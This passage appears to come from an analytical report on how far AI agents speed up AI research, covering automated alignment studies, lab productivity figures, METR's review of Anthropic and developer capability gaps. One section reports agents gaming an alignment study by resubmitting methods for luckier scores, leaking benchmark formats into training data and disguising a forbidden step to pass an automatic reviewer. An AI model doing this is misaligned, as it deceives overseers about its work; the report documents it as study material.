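*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach on a larger scale to alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It covered ten known faults, including deception, flattering agreement with the user and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and shared the results. Each attempt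 was limited to about half an hour on one chip.

Three to five benchmarks (standard tests) measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the percentage by which retraining narrowed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined these scores using a geometric mean, so with two benchmarks, a method that closed 40 per cent of one gap and 10 per cent of the other would score 20 per cent. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

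The best methods reduced all ten faults. For every fault, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

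Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers never saw how their ideas had performed and could not revise them. This put them at a large disadvantage, because a first attempt that missed one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability. The agents could try again, and did so about 150 times per fault.

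Picking the best of 150 attempts also exaggerates its quality. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The results on the unseen benchmark are good evidence that the agents' methods work, but the size of their margin over people is much less certain.

In a separate comparison, 30 runs started from one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 the agents chose their own. The results were similar, which suggests that the agents could manage without an expert's starting idea on this sort of problem. The comparison does not show that they could have chosen the problem or built the benchmarks.

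Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into the training data, or disguised a forbidden step so that the automatic reviewer would approve it. None of these methods became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

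### Open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can take over an entire research project, as many forecasts of explosive progress assume. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

One paper concerned ways to measure and adjust a language model's personality traits. The other concerned a warning for when a model that analyses tables of data becomes unreliable on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, chips for experiments and internet access. An author of the original paper then graded the result like a conference submission.

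Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Instead, the agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started well, with hypotheses close to those the authors had first considered. They then dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few warning signals and, when they failed, concluded that no signal from inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a kind of "proof by example".

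Both agents could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the fault lay with one model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol used real data, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and still made no new contribution.

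Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research, and they plan more tests with newer models. Their result is strong evidence about how these agents performed on these two projects, but fairly weak evidence about AI research a year later.

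People were ahead on ideas in other tests too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes two studies that separated the quality of ideas from the skill of carrying them out. Judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. When experts carried out both sets, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on the researchers' ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that in October 2026, people directing AI agents to create new benchmarks still played a pivotal role, mostly in coming up with ideas.

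Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

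These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model with these results would make the better choice about 42 per cent of the time. The real mix is unknown, so the test shows that AI judgement is improving but not whether it has caught up with people's.

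### Why cheap checking matters

The table arranges the tests of AI working by itself roughly by how easy it is to check the result.

| Task | What judged the result | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | A clock and correctness checks | AI far ahead |
| Supervising a stronger model | An automatic score | AI far ahead, with much more working time |
| Reducing ten alignment failures | Benchmarks, one of them unseen | AI ahead, but people had one attempt |
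| Choosing the next step | Another AI that knew the outcome | AI ahead where people had erred, behind where they had not |
| Answering an open research question | Experts reading a whole paper | AI clearly behind |

When attempts and checks take little time or compute, an AI can make many attempts and keep the best, so mediocre ideas can be enough if the score is reliable. Suppose an agent has only a 2 per cent chance of finding a good method on each try. After 150 independent tries, the chance that it has found at least one is about 95 per cent. But if it can't tell which attempt was good, it has to submit one more or less at random, and its chance of submitting a good method stays at 2 per cent.

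Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues describe a more serious danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). When a task is vague and hard to supervise, people and AI systems may both miss the same systematic errors. A developer could then wrongly believe that it had made its next system safe. A leader that wanted to use its time for defence would be relying on this kind of work.

Checking can't be the whole explanation, though. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a reviewer that repeatedly told them their papers were not good enough, but they still did not find a better approach. AI is also better at some engineering tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded by themselves on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to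 run finished models.

The abilities that are hardest to measure also have the smallest samples. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a typical test with automatic scoring, compares seven models on 36 tasks. Each task has a deliberately poor starting program, an expert's solution and a program that scores the result on a scale between the two. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 756 runs. Kirgis and colleagues had five runs, including two pilots, because an expert had to read each paper closely.

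How much this matters depends on what AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that most of it comes from incremental work, in which developers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI is already good at much of the work, and the remaining human part may be small. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. If a large share does, that research will limit how much AI can speed up progress overall, as in the Amdahl's law scenario.

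### Does a better model bring its successor sooner?

To measure the whole loop, a developer would have to give two teams the same staff and chips, but one an older model and the other a newer one, and compare how long each took to build the next system. None of these tests does that. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that work on automated AI research mostly measures progress within a single problem. It asks whether an agent's experience on one task helps it with the next.

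Chen and colleagues came closer when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65 per cent on an automatic audit of its behaviour, while the released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 therefore did a real step in making a stronger model. But the audit covered only ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether Opus 4.8 could have been released any earlier.

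AIDE², a system from the company Weco, changes the tools and instructions that an AI research agent uses, tests the changes and keeps the ones that score better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares the resulting agents with one that people designed. The human-designed agent is a strong baseline because it scored above six others on 18 machine-learning tasks, although the differences between the leading agents were small compared with the random variation between runs. AIDE² does improve a tool for AI research, but it improves the software around the language model and does not produce a new model.

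There is still no reliable measure of how much gains in AI capability raise the productivity of AI research, which is the most important number for the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be.

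Neither a 52-fold speed-up on one program nor a rejected paper can be converted into a percentage of this kind. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), addresses the pace of progress directly, but it covers one company's records and has no comparison group.

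## The laboratories' own records of faster research

The companies that build the leading AI systems can measure things outsiders cannot, such as what their researchers do all day and how good their unreleased models are. In its November 2026 report on the subject, OpenAI sorts the evidence into inputs (such as staff, chips and AI agents), process (the work researchers do with them) and outputs (improvements in what the models can do). Only outputs can show directly that a developer is moving faster, but inputs are much easier to count, and many of the most striking figures measure them.

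### More agents and more code

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day that month, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The tenth of researchers who used the most AI used at least $23,000 a day.

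Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, or added to its shared programs, in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic has also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

None of this proves faster progress. If Claude writes code that a researcher would otherwise have written, and the researcher spends the time saved on checking it, Claude's share of the code rises but research goes no faster. AI may also write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa, a researcher at METR, mentions colleagues who now make things like diagrams of all the dependencies between tasks in a project (Kwa 2026).

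OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but this is not conclusive either, because the company's stock of chips also grew a great deal over the same period.

Total computing can also stay about the same while its use changes. In August OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, after finding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing it used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Total computing for the training runs it analysed hardly changed, because researchers moved the chips to other models.

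### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa estimated how much extra research the eightfold rise in code could represent. In the simplest version of his model, research output is a weighted product of code and everything else a researcher does. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, even if AI helps with nothing else.

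The result barely depends on how easily code can replace other kinds of work, which would normally be a large source of uncertainty. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved their time to the other work, so coding must have become much faster for them to produce so much in the time left. Kwa gets 2.75 in a case like this, where coding is 23 times as fast and takes up 17 per cent of the day. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good replacement, because researchers will be coding nearly all day. With coding about four times as fast and taking up 95 per cent of the day, Kwa gets 3.07.

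A more productive researcher still needs chips for experiments. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

(researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45

If researchers produce 2.83 times as much while computing stays the same, the company's research becomes 1.77 times as fast. The table also applies the formula to Kwa's less favourable cases.

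| Assumption about the extra code | Output per researcher | Pace of research overall |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as before | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI helps much less with high-stakes code | 2.33–2.66 | 1.6–1.7 |
| In addition, AI writes 1.83 lines where a person would write one | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 |

The 1.83 figure comes from ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial and is very uncertain. Kwa thinks researchers at Anthropic probably produce about 2.5 times as much as they would without coding agents, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but he acknowledges they may write more code partly because coding with AI is fun.

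In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that AI helped mostly with engineering, not research judgement. The formula helps reconcile this with the code figures, because researchers would need to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the pace with the same chips.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's researchers give much higher figures when asked. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent said AI quadrupled their output. By October, in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

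If the 12 were right, then by Greenblatt's formula research at the company would be nearly four times as fast. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey, criticising the number of people asked, the wording and the coarse choice of answers. Programmers in METR's own trial had believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

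OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up, which is harder to answer with a flattering guess. The survey covered 101 people, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months and, in a separate question about computing, 30 per cent.

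Greenblatt's formula converts these answers into speed-ups. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff is as fast as a full team without agents, the agents multiply its pace by (1/0.6)^0.55, or 1.32. The answer about computing implies (1/0.7)^0.45, or 1.17. Both are much lower than 12^0.55, or 3.9. The respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents instead of none, in which case the full benefit would be larger. Their answers were also guesses about a hypothetical trade.

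In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. This is good evidence that the newest model is useful, but it gives little indication of how fast the company's research is progressing.

### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers actually gave these tasks to agents, so the tasks are more relevant than most benchmarks, but the set of them also changes over time.

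For example, suppose OpenAI's success rates stay at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the jobs to two-fifths, the overall rate rises from 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could also have delegated harder jobs as they came to trust the agents more, in which case the reported rise would understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the rise.

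In September OpenAI explained how it had measured success up to July. An AI classifier read session records and judged whether the agent had completed the task, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the earlier data used "successful" fairly generously. The November headline concerns tasks that agents finished on their own.

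Even a success rate of 46 per cent saves little time if checking is slow. On a three-hour task, it saves an average of 83 minutes before checking. If a researcher needs half an hour to check each result, the net gain is 53 minutes, and if checking takes an hour and a half, doing the task alone would have been faster. Some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before they can use it in larger experiments.

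Agents were also weaker at work that leads directly to new models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded on 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analysis tasks, but only 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. They launched training runs successfully 35 per cent of the time.

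Anthropic's comparable measure is the share of research that Claude "leads" while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its part in a project.

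The 26 per cent cannot explain a very large speed-up by itself. If Claude did its share of the work instantly but gave no help with the rest, and research needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Any further speed-up has to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. That extrapolation rests on a short series, and Claude may have taken over the easiest projects first.

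OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, people who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied important insights, and another said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are a few people's memories of their own contributions, but the change between the two models is the sort of sign that Toner and colleagues wanted companies to report.

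### The measured pace of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most widely used measure of output. Epoch AI, which publishes it, finds that the best score across all developers has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster, but the difference is modest, and the two rates come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods.

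A bigger change came earlier, in April 2024, when the best score began to grow about 90 per cent faster. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. AI agents were not writing most of the code at any company then. People had sped up progress by finding a new way to train models, without much help from AI. Any later acceleration could have a similar cause.

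In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that the rate of progress had not risen, and read results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. The steady gain of 14 points a year supports him. OpenAI's later figures on delegated tasks show a rise that points the other way, though a change in the mix of tasks could account for some of it.

A public index includes only models that outsiders can test. thezvi concedes that, judging from released models alone, one could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that companies have not released.

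### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. They published their report on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, data on staffing and spending on agents, staff survey results and about 15 interviews with senior researchers. It withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

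For its main estimate, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

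The estimate depends noticeably on which models are in the data. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then at 1.7 in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it added models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Each addition raised the estimate, as a real and growing acceleration would, but the newest models also have the shortest record.

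METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Training compute at a company like Anthropic grows every year, but steady growth adds about the same amount to progress each year, so only faster growth could have explained a faster pace. METR guessed, though it was very uncertain, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. These could include better data and new training methods that people invented.

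In September Anthropic still did not report that AI had produced a sustained doubling of its pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR's central figures are therefore compatible with the pace having doubled without AI alone having doubled it. But 1.7 is close to 2 and the 80 per cent is a guess, so one could easily conclude the opposite. METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

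Staff told METR that research was moving faster mainly because AI helped people, and that AI did little work entirely on its own. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but that it might soon. More worryingly, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed evidence suggesting that growth could be accelerating continuously, instead of having moved once to a faster rate.

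Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR regrets that the public therefore has to trust its judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He argued that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

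METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them. That makes it a more credible judge than Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and would presumably benefit if its research looked fast. But METR's researchers disagreed about the evidence, much of which could be interpreted in more than one way.

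The index may exaggerate the acceleration. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. METR also thought that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, or that its records might understate it. Either would make the later pace look faster than it was. But the pace could rise further if AI automates more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident.

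### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Research can double in pace without the acceleration sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues derived their 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from the condition that *E* be above 1. Let *k* be the number of index points a developer gains when its algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold (one unit of natural logarithm), adjusted for the direct effect of efficiency on new discoveries. The condition holds if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/*k*, so the 15 per cent threshold implies a *k* of about 6.5.

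This value of *k* is plausible. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Forethought estimated, and the direct effect is small, better algorithms add about 1.10 × 6.5, or 7, points a year. That is half of the 14 points that Epoch measures, so larger training runs and other sources would account for the rest.

At the threshold, compounding would double research productivity every five points, or about every four months at Epoch's pace. At the estimated actual return of 9 per cent per point, it would double every eight points, or about every seven months.

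The 9 per cent rests on engineers' reports about themselves, and several other inputs are guesses too:

- Turning those reports into a gain for research as a whole requires an assumption about how much experiments and judgement hold engineers back.
- Companies do not publish how fast their algorithms improve, so *k* depends on outside estimates.
- A single average hides any change in the return as AI gets better, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

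In a note on the paper, METR researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, which the November report addresses.

METR's doubling can therefore stand in for the engineers' reports. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from training compute, and compute kept growing at the same rate, the part due to algorithms must have tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5, for the total to double. The table shows what this implies if AI caused the whole increase and growth in staff and chips just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

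| Reading of METR's result | Rise in algorithm research | Index points gained meanwhile | Return per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubled over a year, with points gained at Epoch's rate | 3-fold | 14 | 8% |
| Same, but Anthropic gained points 1.9 times as fast | 3-fold | 27 | 4% |
| Pace tripled over a year, the top of METR's range | 5-fold | 14 | 12% |
| Pace doubled, but all within the last half-year | 3-fold | 7 | 17% |

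In the first three rows the return is below 15 per cent, and in the first two it is also below the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Averaged over the year, the November findings do not push the calibration past the threshold, although they alarmed many people. The calibration does pass the threshold in the last row, so the timing of the gain matters more than its size. Readers cannot determine the timing from the public version of METR's report, because Anthropic removed the evidence on continuous acceleration, among other material.

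Even below the threshold, the feedback adds to the progress that chips and staff would produce without it. Training compute has been tripling every year, according to Kwa.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

OpenAI's measured improvement of about 17 per cent and Anthropic's 90 per cent have different baselines. Anthropic's figure compares the company with its own past, while OpenAI's compares recent frontier models with an outside trend for all developers. A company that had been progressing slowly could show a large acceleration against its own past when it was only catching up with other developers.

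The records of inputs suggest that the tools, at least, have spread. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on coding agents, and both companies sell versions of those agents, so a rival can buy much of the same help. A rival cannot buy the unreleased models, however. Anthropic's researchers had three newer models than the public did during METR's visit, and METR's estimate of the acceleration rose when it included them. If these models also sped up research, some of the gain stayed inside the company for at least a few months. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap also suggests that Anthropic has an advantage it has not shared, since the company evidently believes it knows things its rivals could use.

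Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and then does research at 1.9 times its old pace for a year. If the follower speeds up just as much at the same moment, the lead in time falls to a little over three months. If the follower speeds up by only 17 per cent, the lead grows to a little over a year. A record of faster research at the leading company is consistent with either outcome, and METR examined only Anthropic.

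## The measured gap between leading and following developers

Anthropic's research may be moving at about twice its earlier pace, but that widens the company's lead only if its rivals have not sped up as much. Outsiders can check this by comparing each developer's released models. Up to the spring of 2026, test scores show no American laboratory pulling away from the others. Other developers, most of them Chinese, trailed these laboratories by two to ten months, depending on the test. Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that the gap between the two groups has started to grow, though limits on chips and copying could explain growth of that size without automated research.

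### How scores become months

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters (the numbers set by training) of an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the gap between China and the United States.

Researchers estimate a lag by taking the follower's best score today and looking up when the leaders were last at that level. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by these scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

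Epoch AI made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The lag was four months under this generous rule, and six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

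The average difference in score was 8 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

These estimates also cover only past gaps, because nobody can measure how long a gap lasts until a follower closes it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 51, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. If open models don't reach 60 until March 2027, that lag will have been about nine months, and no estimate made in June could have included it.

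### One model with four different lags

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its open model V4 Pro in April 2026. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested it. CAISI published its results in May, and AISI followed in July with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Their results differ greatly from each other and from DeepSeek's own.

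| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included two benchmarks that developers could not easily have trained on. In one of them, PortBench, models rewrite programs in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100, so close to the maximum that these tests could not show a large gap in ability.

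Although CAISI is an American agency and might prefer a Chinese model to score poorly, it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a science benchmark to make sure it was running the model properly. The gap on PortBench is also too wide to come from small choices about method.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, shows a similar pattern. In Moonshot's own published results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking.

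Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests without making it much better at anything else. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suspects that their developers tune more aggressively to public tests. To limit such tuning, Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps some of its test data secret. AISI, however, thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it did not spend time getting the best performance out of them.

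Unreleased models, such as the three that Anthropic had during METR's visit, make the true gap longer than the measured one. A follower that matches a rival's released model may still be several months behind the model that rival is using for research.

Gaps expressed as percentages can mislead even more than gaps expressed in months. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March. On Epoch's index, the 8-point gap between open and closed models is only about 5 per cent of the leading score, yet it represents more than half a year of progress. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so a small percentage does not mean a small lead.

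### First place among the top laboratories

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

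The longest lead dates from a time when AI systems did very little AI research, and leads have been shorter since AI took on more of it. A strongly compounding lead would produce the opposite pattern. But these figures overstate how often companies replaced one another. The table uses Epoch's scores for the leading companies' main releases over one winter.

| Model | Company | Released | Score | Days until the next leader |
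|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | – |

In two of the five handovers, one OpenAI model overtook another. Each new leader beat the last by 0.7 to 1.7 points, or two to six weeks of progress at the usual pace. These margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167, so the order of the top few models is partly luck.

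How long a company stays at the top also depends on how often companies release models. If two equally good companies each release a model every two months, a month apart, each will lead for a month at a time, and neither will ever be more than a month ahead.

Meta's recovery is better evidence against a lead that feeds itself. Its Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 130.6, about 14 points below the best model that week. This comparison exaggerates how far behind Meta was, because Scout was the smaller of the two Llama 4 models it released then. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, less than 3 points below the leader. Meta, one of the largest buyers of AI chips, closed most of the gap while AI was writing more and more of its rivals' code.

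By the autumn, different rankings gave different orders. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta as the third-ranked company. A month later, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and noted that Google led Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Benaich invests in AI companies but has no obvious reason to prefer one of these three.

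Public scores cannot rule out a widening lead inside one company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions that Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it to the public. If laboratories hold back their best models for longer, the gap between those models could grow while public scores stay close.

### Closed models against open and Chinese ones

This gap is larger and has more measurements, though few of them use the same method. The table lists them in order of publication.

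| Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
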